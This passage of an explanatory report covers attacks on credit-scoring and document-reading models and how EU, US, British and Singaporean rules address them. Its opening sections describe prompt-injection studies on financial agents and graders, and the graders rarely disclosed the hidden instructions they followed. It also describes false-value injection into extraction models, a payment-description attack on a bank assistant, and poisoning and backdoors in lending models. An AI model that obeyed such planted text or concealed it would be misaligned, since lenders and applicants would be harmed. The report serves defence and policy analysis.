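Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a wider range of attack success rates in *FinVault*. They built simulated financial systems in which agents could take actions such as approving a loan, and attacked them with typed requests instead of documents. In the credit and lending category, success rates ranged from 2.7% against two Claude models to 41.3% against Qwen3-Max. Most models resisted attacks better in lending than in insurance, which the researchers attribute to lending's clear numerical rules. In one test, someone posing as a colleague asked an agent to approve 1.5 million yuan for a customer who earned 15,000 yuan a month. The policy allowed 15 times monthly income, or 225,000 yuan, and the agent refused.

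The explanation is plausible, but the category is a weak test of it because it includes insurance claims and employee share schemes, while mortgage lending appears under risk management. If the numerical rules protect the bank, the bank can also enforce them in ordinary software, where a message cannot override a limit.

Separate filters are not yet a good substitute. The best of the three that Yang and colleagues tested caught 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of ordinary requests. *PhantomLint* (2025) looks only for prompts hidden from human readers in a document.

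A bank also cannot rely on a model's output to reveal an attack. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, hid instructions in essays and research papers that language models graded. Across about 40,000 trials, the instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points for three leading model families, but by nearly 20 for the small GPT-4o mini. The leading models' responses mentioned the hidden text in only 1.4% of trials, so a lender may be receiving attacks even if its logs show none.

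### A model that only copies out the figures

A more cautious design limits the language model to data extraction. It reads a payslip and fills in fixed fields, such as the employer, the date and the monthly income, and a conventional model computes the score. An instruction to approve the loan then has no effect, because the language model has no field for approval. The wording of a description no longer matters either, unless the bank extracts a field that depends on it. The validator can again calculate how much a change in each feature could add to the score.

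The applicant can still try to get a false number into one of the fields. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested attacks on five models that extracted data from industrial documents, such as safety sheets and suppliers' offers. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, although three small open models account for much of that. Claude Sonnet, the most robust model, almost never followed instructions to ignore its task, leave something out or change the format, with success rates between 0% and 5%. But attacks that gave it a false value worked 45% of the time, and always worked on GPT-4o.

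A false value is harder for a model to reject because it looks like a correction, and accepting a correction is often right. Financial text can influence a model in a similar way without any attack. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that language models tended to adopt the investment rating in an analyst's report, and that one model gave a different rating after the researchers removed the report's rating.

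A document may also contain a false figure without any hidden text, and a model can extract that figure perfectly and still be wrong. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice forged documents. The paper lists the fraud-detection firm Scam.ai as its affiliation, although some of the authors are independent researchers. The researchers used AI agents to put the names and details of invented applicants into real bank statements, payslips and tax forms, and left the amounts unchanged. Three experienced loan reviewers, who did not know about the forgeries, gave 132 judgements, of which 14 (10.6%) raised a concern that the edits had caused.

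All 14 concerns were about account or tax numbers that did not match, and none of the reviewers' remarks about a document's appearance identified an edit. The editing software had left mismatched numbers within or between many of the files, and the researchers deliberately kept them. A program that compared the numbers could have flagged 101 of the 132 files. A more careful forger would remove the mismatches. The study is also too small to show how well reviewers do in general.

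Watson and colleagues recommend checking extracted values against several sources. If a payslip gives an income of €2,900 but the employer pays €2,400 into the applicant's account each month, the bank should stop the application, whether the cause is a forgery, an injection or a reading error. The bank should also compare the extracted text with an image of the page, because the text that software extracts from a PDF can differ from what a person sees, even without a hidden instruction (*What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, 2026).

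These checks are stronger if the applicant does not supply the second source. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) proposes accepting data only from authenticated sources, such as the applicant's bank, which leaves her much less room to design a deceptive input. But even a genuine bank record contains text that other people wrote. The security firm Blue41 sent €0.02 to an account at the Dutch bank bunq with a crafted payment description. When the account holder asked bunq's AI assistant about recent transactions, the description could make it show a convincing phishing message (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*). A lender that reads applicants' transactions can avoid this by giving the model only the amounts, dates and payment codes.

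## European Union rules for credit models

Two European Union laws are relevant to the attacks described so far. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, names several of them in one article, but its duties for credit scoring start only in December 2027 and may never apply to some models that banks already use. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers a bank's computer systems even if the model running on them is simple, but it deals mainly with break-ins, outages and suppliers.

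### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Their instructions for use must state their accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, such as a blank field in credit bureau data. Cybersecurity concerns deliberate interference, and Lewis Silkin quotes the rule that systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance".

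Article 15 then lists types of attack and weakness, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The law gives no credit examples, so the right-hand column matches its terms to cases from earlier sections.

| Term in Article 15 | A case from credit |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A fraud ring repays 60 boat loans until the bank has labelled them as good |
| Model poisoning, through pretrained components | A bank downloads a doctored model file and builds its credit model on it |
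| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An attacker alters a bad loan until the network stops flagging it |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone works out whether a borrower's record is among a foundation model's examples |
| Model flaws | A boosted model refuses at a utilisation of 0.60, approves at 0.58 and refuses again at 0.56 |

The provider of the system must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks "where appropriate", and the measures must suit the risks. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy, perturbation budget or test. Article 13 requires the provider to state in the instructions the level of robustness and security it has tested for, but the provider chooses the test. RLN, the Lending Club network, was unharmed by an older gradient attack but missed every defaulter under the newer one, so a provider could run only the older attack and truthfully report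 that RLN had passed.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in the article and hope to inform the benchmarks and standards meant to add detail to it. Part of the difficulty is terminology. Nolte and colleagues explain that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance both to attacks and to non-malicious changes, such as a shift in who applies for loans. The Act classifies resistance to attacks as cybersecurity.

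The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15 is a poor fit for some attackers of credit models. An applicant is entitled to fill in the form, and an employee may be entitled to edit loan records. The article's list of attacks is wider, since it covers any input designed to make a model err, whoever submits it. But when an applicant reports an income of €2,900 instead of €2,400, a scorecard processes the false figure as intended. A court could well decide that this is ordinary fraud, which the bank should catch by checking payslips, and that Article 15 does not apply.

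### Which credit models count, and who must comply

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, these include systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud. Models that score only companies therefore fall outside this category, as do card-fraud models, although altered payments can fool card-fraud models too.

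In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on the list of high-risk systems. According to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, they confirm that scoring for consumer loans and mortgages is high-risk whether the lender runs its own system or a third party supplies one. A system used solely for pricing is not high-risk. A transformer that reads loan descriptions only to set the interest rate could therefore fall outside the high-risk duties, even though Schwab and Kriebel found mispricing when small edits changed such a model's output.

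A bank probably cannot avoid the high-risk label by having a person sign off the credit decision. In its chapter on recruitment, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treats a system as high-risk if it appreciably influences the choice, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The same chapter exempts software that only recognises and organises the information in CVs, because this is a narrow procedural task. If supervisors reason the same way about credit, a language model that only copies the income from a payslip into a form might be exempt too. The high-risk rules would then not cover a component that attackers can fool by planting false values in a document. A bank that builds the document reader and the credit score as one system would find it harder to have the reader treated separately.

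The provider of a system must ensure that it meets Article 15. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the results. Most of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops built their models in house, so they would be both provider and deployer. They would also assess their own compliance, because outside assessors are currently involved only for the biometric systems in Annex III.

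A bank that buys an AI system can still become its provider. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways this can happen: the bank puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Using a general-purpose tabular model to score borrowers would be an example of the third.

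Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the original developer must then give the new provider documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. These duties do not apply if the developer clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service may not be enough to keep the developer's own system out of the high-risk class, because under the draft, it also matters whether sales material and examples promote such uses. DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet.

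Other suppliers of components must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access they will give. This rule does not apply to those who publish free, open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models. A bank that trains a network with PyTorch Lightning, which attackers tampered with in April 2026, therefore cannot use the rule to demand information or access from the library's maintainers, and must check the library on its own.

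### Old scorecards and models rebuilt every year

The duties for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date does not depend on the standards being ready, and warns companies against counting on another extension.

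Under Article 111(2), systems already in service on that date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A scorecard that a bank adopted in 2024 and never alters would therefore stay outside the Act, even if it counts as AI.

The exemption applies to the product, whichever customer buys it. According to the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, if one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market before the deadline, the provider may keep supplying others without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A vendor could therefore sell an unchanged credit model to its first bank in November 2027 and to a second in 2029 without Article 15 applying to either sale.

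It is harder to say whether a model's design has changed significantly when a bank rebuilds it from fresh data. For example, if a lender introduces a boosted model in March 2027 and refits it every March with the same features and settings, every tree will be new by March 2028.

The recitals of the original Act equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that affects compliance or the system's purpose and that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment. A model from before the deadline never had such an assessment, so the test does not fit it well. A bank can argue that the design consists of the features, the algorithm and the purpose, and that the yearly refit is routine maintenance. A supervisor can answer that security depends on the fitted trees. Poisoned records affect the model at the refit, which could add a leaf that approves any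 applicant who writes "boat".

| What the bank does | Does Article 15 apply after 2 December 2027? |
|---|---|
| Keeps an old scorecard with the same weights | No |
| Buys an unchanged vendor model first sold before the deadline | No |
| Refits an old boosted model each year, same features and settings | Unsettled |
| Replaces the example loans in an old foundation model | Unsettled |
| Replaces an old boosted model with a neural network in 2028 | Yes |
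| Introduces a new scorecard in 2028 | Only if the scorecard is an AI system |

Changing a foundation model's example loans can matter as much as changing its weights. Djilani and colleagues made TabPFNv2 much more robust by changing only the examples, and a careless change could presumably weaken the model just as easily.

The rule may also discourage banks from fixing vulnerable models. Adversarially training an old network, as the Luxembourg team did with RLN, would probably count as a significant change if a bank did it in 2028. The bank would then have to meet all the high-risk duties, which it would avoid by leaving the network as it was. Lenders who intend to harden their models therefore have a reason to do so before December 2027.

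### Is a logistic regression an AI system?

The Act covers only AI systems, so model complexity can determine whether it applies. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The system must be able to operate with some independence from people, but it need not learn after deployment. On that wording alone, a fitted scorecard seems to qualify, because its weights are fitted to past loans and it predicts defaults without human help.

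The European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act*, 2025) and formally adopted them in July. Paragraph 42 of the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", on the grounds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats long-established use as a sign of this.

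At first many readers took this as a general exemption. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, said only that such methods could fall out of scope, and criticized the examples for lacking an obvious logic.

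The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the paragraph excludes regression only in the context its heading describes, which is improving mathematical optimisation, and that the law covers regression everywhere else. This seems the better reading for credit, because a scorecard predicts what a borrower will do and does not speed up an optimisation procedure. The other examples under that heading are climate simulations and the allocation of satellite bandwidth, and elsewhere the guidelines list fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an ordinary case of machine learning.

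A separate exclusion covers "simple prediction systems", but its examples only predict an average, such as using last week's mean temperature as tomorrow's forecast. A scorecard with 22 inputs does much more. However, banks have used logistic regression for decades, and the guidelines treat long use as a sign of basic data processing. The guidelines are not binding and rule out any automatic list of which systems are covered, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

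The May 2026 draft does not settle the question either. Its general part says that a system must be an AI system before it can be high-risk, and points to the earlier guidelines for the definition. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidance a draft on 12 November.

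### Should simple models be exempt?

In its 2021 opinion on the original proposal, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked for an exemption for stand-alone regressions and decision trees used under human supervision, where their effect on the credit assessment was minor. In March 2026 the ECB asked lawmakers to exclude generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, from the high-risk class when lenders use them for credit scoring (European Central Bank, 2026). The second request did not mention decision trees, and it did not cover regressions that form part of a more complex AI system.

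The ECB's main argument is that a small, stable set of parameters fully explains how a regression model works, and that standard statistical tools can measure what each parameter does. It sees the AI Act's stricter duties as a response to the problems of black-box models. Banks already validate their regressions under close supervision, so more rules would add cost without reducing much risk. The Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL wants the Act itself to exclude linear and logistic regression from the definition of AI.

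Several results from earlier sections also support the ECB's position on security grounds. A validator can calculate a short scorecard's worst case exactly, and the scorecard has little capacity to hide a backdoor or memorise borrowers.

The ECB bases its argument on transparency, but transparency also helps attackers, as the Nairobi experiment showed when participants saw the weights. The July regulation lists the risks that the high-risk duties address, including opacity, bias and third-party attacks. Making a model easy to explain addresses only some of these risks.

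The cost argument is also weaker for Article 15 than for the rest of the Act. If a validator can compute the worst case by hand, showing it to a supervisor takes little work, and the article already requires only measures that suit the risk. Record-keeping, quality management and technical documentation probably account for most of the burden that worries banks. Lawmakers could relax those requirements for short scorecards and keep the security duty.

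Exempting models by family would also produce odd results. A regression on 1,000 transaction features would be exempt, even though many tiny changes together can move its score a long way, while a readable tree with two questions would not be. The 2021 proposal to exempt trees looks risky in hindsight, because a single flipped answer badly hurt most of the small trees in the Rashomon study. A limit on how far an applicant could move the score would match the risk more closely than a rule based on the type of model, though it would be harder to write into law.

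The July regulation did not adopt the ECB's proposal and left the definition of an AI system and the credit entry in Annex III unchanged. A bank that introduces a scorecard in 2028 must therefore either treat it as high-risk or be ready to justify why it is not.

### What DORA already requires

DORA applies to a regression model whether or not the model counts as AI. The law makes a bank's management responsible for the risks of its information and communication technology (ICT). The bank must keep an inventory of its systems and data, protect them, control changes to them, monitor them for unusual activity and be able to restore them. These rules cover a scorecard stored in a database as well as the server it runs on.

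After an incident, the bank must judge how serious it was, for example from the number of customers affected, the data lost and the cost. If the incident is major, the bank sends its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying it as such, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. It sends a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice and a final one about a month later. If an intruder lowered the cut-off on a lending model over a weekend, the bank might have to report the incident before it knew how many bad loans it had approved.

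Banks must test the systems behind their important functions at least once a year. Institutions selected by supervisors must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally every three years. In these tests, specialists study which criminals are likely to attack the bank and how they work, then imitate them against the live systems without most staff knowing. The testers could try to reach the credit model's weights or past loan records. The law does not require them to attack the scoring formula itself, so a bank could pass even if applicants could manipulate its model through the applications they submit.

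DORA also requires banks to keep a register of their ICT contracts and to write audit, security and exit rights into them. European supervisors directly oversee the suppliers that the financial system depends on most. These rules matter for a hosted foundation model because the supplier receives past loan records with each request. They help less with open-source packages, for which a bank often has no contract, but the bank must still manage that risk as part of its own systems.

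DORA is strongest against attacks that need no knowledge of machine learning. The stolen passwords in the LiteLLM case would count as a security incident, and so would an employee secretly relabelling old defaults. DORA's incident rules fit the boat-loan fraud ring much less well, because nobody broke into anything, the payments were real and the records were accurate when the bank labelled them. The same is true of an applicant who crosses a decision tree's threshold with a small false change. Article 15 would add new requirements for such cases, but only for the models it covers.

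### Capital models and two supervisors

Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and they need their supervisor's permission to do so. In 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. It expects banks to be able to explain such models adequately and to show that better performance justifies the added complexity. The neural network in the Banco de España comparison would probably not meet the second expectation, since the simpler XGBoost predicted better. The guide exempts generalised linear regression from the stricter expectations. The guide can therefore discourage needless complexity, which may reduce the attack surface, but an explainable model can still be easy to fool.

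The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, but not these capital models. The two are closely tied because banking rules require a capital model to play an essential role in approving loans. The European Central Bank warns that two supervisors may therefore give a bank conflicting instructions, most likely at different times. For example, an authority enforcing the AI Act might tell a bank to retrain its model against attacks. Retraining changes the predictions, and if the change to the capital model is material, the bank needs the banking supervisor's permission first.

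National market surveillance authorities, not the ECB, enforce the AI Act. In Germany, the financial supervisor BaFin has that role for AI used in regulated financial services, according to Legal 500. These authorities must report findings relevant to banking supervision to the ECB. The ECB asked for an explicit legal basis to share information with them too, since its inspectors may see weaknesses in a credit model that they have no power to pursue under the Act.

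In a comparison published in November 2025, the EBA found no significant contradictions between the Act and EU banking and payments law, though it expected banks to need some effort to integrate the two. Compliance with certain banking rules counts as compliance with parts of the Act, including some monitoring and logging duties. This does not apply to Article 15, so a bank cannot meet that article simply by submitting its DORA documentation.

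BaFin's non-binding guidance of December 2025 on ICT risks in the use of AI explains how DORA's requirements apply to an AI system from development through operation to retirement. A bank that follows it will at least have a record of its training data, model files and outside components, which it would also need for Article 15 of the AI Act.

### The missing standard

Article 15 leaves the detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one for the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282. According to Legal 500, the technical standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished in November 2026. If the cybersecurity standard is not ready by December 2027, banks will have to meet the requirement without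 an agreed way to show that they have done so.

The July regulation repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them. This additional route could suit a company that sells scoring software, but it is unlikely to help a bank that builds a model for its own use, because the bank puts no product on the market.

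## United States guidance of 2026, with Britain and Singapore

American bank supervisors rely heavily on guidance, which advises banks and examiners but is not binding like a law. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk. The new guidance covers ordinary credit models but does not name any attacks. In November one of the regulators gave its examiners a framework for assessing generative AI and AI agents. This framework names several attacks, but it applies mainly to models other than ordinary credit models.

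### The April guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued new guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve published it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should inventory, validate and monitor their models. The OCC sent the new text to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

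The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A boosted credit model qualifies, and a scorecard fitted by regression probably does too, but a fixed rule such as a minimum age does not. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to matter to smaller banks only if they have unusually many or complex models.

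Under the guidance, a model's risk depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk depends on the quality of the input data and rises with the model's complexity and the number and importance of its assumptions. Materiality reflects how much business depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. A boosted model that decides all of a bank's car loans therefore needs more testing than a scorecard that decides the same loans, and far more than a boosted model that sorts incoming post.

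The agencies do not mention attacks, adversarial tests or cybersecurity anywhere in the guidance. They list the usual tests, such as trying the model on loans it was not trained on and on a later period, comparing alternative methods and checking data quality. These tests can show that a model predicts badly, but most of them depend on the records not having been falsified.

The fraud ring in the boat-loan example repaid 60 loans until a tree gave boat buyers with nearly full credit cards a default risk of 5%. If the ring then took out 200 more boat loans of €8,000 each and repaid none, the model would predict 10 defaults and the bank would get 200. Comparing predictions with outcomes, as the guidance recommends, would reveal the difference, but only after the bank had paid out €1.6 million.

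The agencies also suggest benchmarking a model against other models where its theory is hard to evaluate, which could reveal the problem before the bank used the model. A scorecard fitted to the same poisoned loans gave these borrowers a risk of about 16%. A validator would find them by looking for groups on which the two models disagree, but would probably miss them by comparing only the AUCs, because the group contains 80 of about 10,000 loans.

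The agencies also ask banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or methods. This matters for security too, because an altered loan that fools one model often fools others, as happened in the Lending Club transfer tests.

For vendor models, the agencies recommend that the bank learn about the design, development data and performance. They accept that the vendor may withhold code. These steps would not uncover the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

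The agencies write that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

### The OCC framework for "super intelligence"

The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC addressed them on 4 November in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what the law used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and edited it.

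The OCC (2026) framework lists 16 areas for examiners to consider, including permitted uses, human oversight, data, suppliers, cybersecurity and testing. Its main idea is that controls should grow with the damage a system could do if it failed or was misused. Banks may classify systems by the possible consequences, how much authority the systems are given and how closely people supervise them, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the technology. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

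This approach puts much less weight on complexity than the April guidance does. That is an advantage for credit, because a short scorecard that grants loans automatically can lose more money than a large network that summarises meetings. But the approach does not measure how easy a model is to fool. A scorecard and a boosted model that automatically decide the same loans would get the same rating for consequences and autonomy, even though a tiny change in card utilisation can flip the boosted model's decision, but not the scorecard's, for an applicant well short of approval.

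The framework includes a sample method for sorting AI uses into four tiers. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the factors the method scores, among them how reversible a decision is, how sensitive the data are and whether the bank can explain the result to a refused applicant. "Real-time credit decisioning" is in Tier 1, the most critical, while underwriting in which AI only assists is in Tier 2.

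The cybersecurity part lists prompt injection, data and model poisoning, model extraction and leaks of sensitive information, according to the National Law Review. These attacks may not require a conventional break-in. The list omits evasion, the most obvious way for an applicant to attack a scoring model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that examiners may treat an agent's permissions and access to tools as part of its attack surface. A language model that can only copy an income into a form would therefore have a smaller attack surface than one that can also approve the loan.

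Testing is central to the framework, and the OCC wants broader testing for uses with more impact or autonomy, according to Arnold & Porter's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Bank Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). But the framework creates no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner can ask how a bank tests for prompt injection but cannot use the framework to fault a weak answer.

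### Where an ordinary credit model falls

According to a footnote in the framework, the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic ones. The table applies this distinction to models from earlier sections. Its third row is an inference, because neither document addresses such models directly.

| Model | Document that covers it | Attacks named in it |
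|---|---|---|
| Scorecard fitted by regression | April guidance, most likely | None |
| Boosted trees or random forest | April guidance | None |
| Tabular foundation model | Probably the April guidance | None |
| Language model that reads payslips | OCC framework | Prompt injection, poisoning, extraction, leaks |
| AI agent that underwrites loans | OCC framework | The same |

The split puts boosted trees, the most common type of machine-learning credit model, under the document that does not mention security. Boosted trees are open to all the attacks in the last column except prompt injection. If a bank trained a boosted model and fine-tuned a language model on records that a fraud ring had poisoned, only the language model would come under the document that warns of poisoning.

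An OCC examiner could still ask the questions about poisoning when reviewing a boosted model. The OCC lists credit decisions and fraud detection among the uses its framework covers, and its definition of super intelligence is as broad as the legal definition of AI. The framework is the OCC's own, however, so a bank supervised only by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC might never be asked those questions.

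### Unsafe practices and customer data

The general duty to operate safely and soundly applies to every model, whichever document covers it. In its December 2023 risk report, the OCC listed credit scoring as a use of AI and cybersecurity as one of AI's risks. It told banks that existing safety standards apply even where guidance does not mention AI, according to Fox Business' *Banking regulator warns financial firms about AI risks*. Arnold & Porter note that the agency has repeated this point about new technology in general.

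An examiner could use this power against a bank that kept lending through a model after learning that criminals had worked out how to beat it. It would be much harder to use against a bank that had not run an attack test, because the April guidance doesn't call for one and rules out criticism even of banks that skip the tests it does recommend. The power is therefore easiest to use after a loss. The OCC is also changing how it uses its powers. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* describes a proposal on the agency's enforcement and supervisory standards.

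Information security rules give examiners a firmer basis. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, banks must protect customer information against unauthorised disclosure, misuse and alteration, and must test their main controls. These rules apply when an employee secretly relabels old defaults as repaid, or when someone steals the example loans that a tabular foundation model uses, because both involve customer records. In either case, examiners can ask for access controls and logs, whatever type of model uses the data.

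Like DORA, these rules do little about an applicant who misreports her income or a fraud ring that repays its first loans. Three weeks after the April guidance, the OCC's half-yearly risk report warned that AI lets criminals commit fraud quickly and attack banks with less skill than before, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026).

### State examiners and the Treasury's framework

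State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). They also license many non-bank lenders, which the April guidance does not address. On 16 September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a framework for examining how these firms use AI.

The framework gives examiners opening questions, a list of documents to request, and an optional worksheet for sorting each use of AI by risk (National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*). Extra modules for non-banks cover vendors, model risk and consumer protection. The framework adds no legal duties, and each state decides how much of it to adopt. For a small lender that has never listed its models, the request for a list may be the most useful part, because the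 lender needs to know which models it has in order to protect them.

New York's guidance of 10 September explains a binding rule, the state's Cybersecurity Regulation, but it creates no new duties either. Firms under the regulation must assess their cyber risks, and the regulator now says AI may materially change those risks (National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision*). A New York lender that moved from a scorecard to a hosted foundation model would therefore have good reason to update its assessment.

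The state framework draws on an industry text that banks use voluntarily, the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Treasury, the US finance ministry, released it in February 2026. It follows up a 2024 Treasury report, which suggested that the general AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could be tailored to finance (Mondo Visione's *U.S. Department Of The Treasury Releases Report On Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity*). The 2024 report also warned that large banks build their own AI, while small banks often lack the data to do so and depend more on vendors.

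### Britain and Singapore on complexity and attack tests

Britain's main document is SS1/23, a set of model risk principles that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, published in May 2023. It took effect a year later for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The PRA expects these banks to sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity. When judging the complexity of newer techniques, banks can consider how hard the model is to interpret and whether it uses unstructured data such as text. A boosted model should therefore receive more scrutiny than a scorecard for the same loans, and a transformer that reads loan descriptions should receive more still.

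SS1/23 has five principles, which cover identifying and classifying models, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently, and limiting the harm when they perform badly. None deals specifically with attacks. In both respects SS1/23 resembles the American guidance of April. The two differ more in force, because the PRA expects banks to meet its principles and has not promised to spare any that depart from them.

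The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, so they cover both a boosted credit model and a chatbot (The Business Times, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). Firms must meet the expectations on oversight and inventories from October 2027 and those on controls, including testing, by October 2028.

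Risk assessments in Singapore cover factors such as the consequences of poor performance and the autonomy of the system, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). MAS scrutinises credit decisions more strictly because they matter so much to customers. In this respect its approach is closer to the OCC framework than to SS1/23. However, MAS also wants a firm considering an outside tool to look first at the model's transparency and explainability.

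MAS lists testing and cybersecurity among the controls that firms should strengthen as their risk grows. Its November 2025 draft also named prompt injection and data poisoning, but as ways to corrupt the answers of generative AI (Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025)). A supervisor in Singapore can use a single document to ask how a bank tests and secures its boosted credit model, which American examiners cannot do. The press accounts describe no specific attack test, so the bank would still choose its own.

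| Document | Does complexity raise scrutiny? | Does it ask for attack tests? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Yes | No |
| OCC framework | Less than consequences and autonomy do | Names attacks and stresses testing, but sets no test |
| Britain's SS1/23 | Yes | No principle on attacks |
| Singapore's guidelines | Reported factors are consequences and autonomy | Testing and cybersecurity in general terms |

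Among these four, only the American documents come with an explicit statement that they set no enforceable standards. The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the four that lists attacks in binding law.

### Should guidance stay light?

The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to cut unnecessary burden and match examinations to risk. The agencies also said it reflects industry feedback. A lender with one scorecard and a few thousand loans would waste money on a process built for a bank with hundreds of models. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks they need not validate every model each year. In Singapore, the firms MAS consulted also strongly supported general principles applied in proportion to risk.

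Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called in July for a lighter touch on low-risk uses of AI and said she was working with foreign regulators to emphasise innovation (Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*). Her argument is hard to apply to credit scoring, which the OCC and MAS both place among the more serious uses.

A better argument for flexible guidance is that attack tests go out of date. If regulators had required only the older gradient attack, the fragile network RLN would have passed, which could have given both the bank and its supervisor false confidence. Rewriting the rule would have taken much longer than writing the new attack.

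Critics have focused on the exclusion of generative AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that bankers have to work out the hardest questions for themselves, and cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks' models, because it covers every industry and almost nobody was using generative AI in 2021. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks are among criminals' favourite targets and that AI use in such hostile settings has outpaced the frameworks meant to govern it.

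The OCC framework addresses part of this criticism, but only for banks the OCC supervises. The objection about hostile settings applies equally to ordinary credit models, which the framework largely leaves to the April guidance. A bank could follow the April guidance fully, choose RLN over the far more robust STG because RLN's AUC is slightly higher, and have no reason to test either model under attack.

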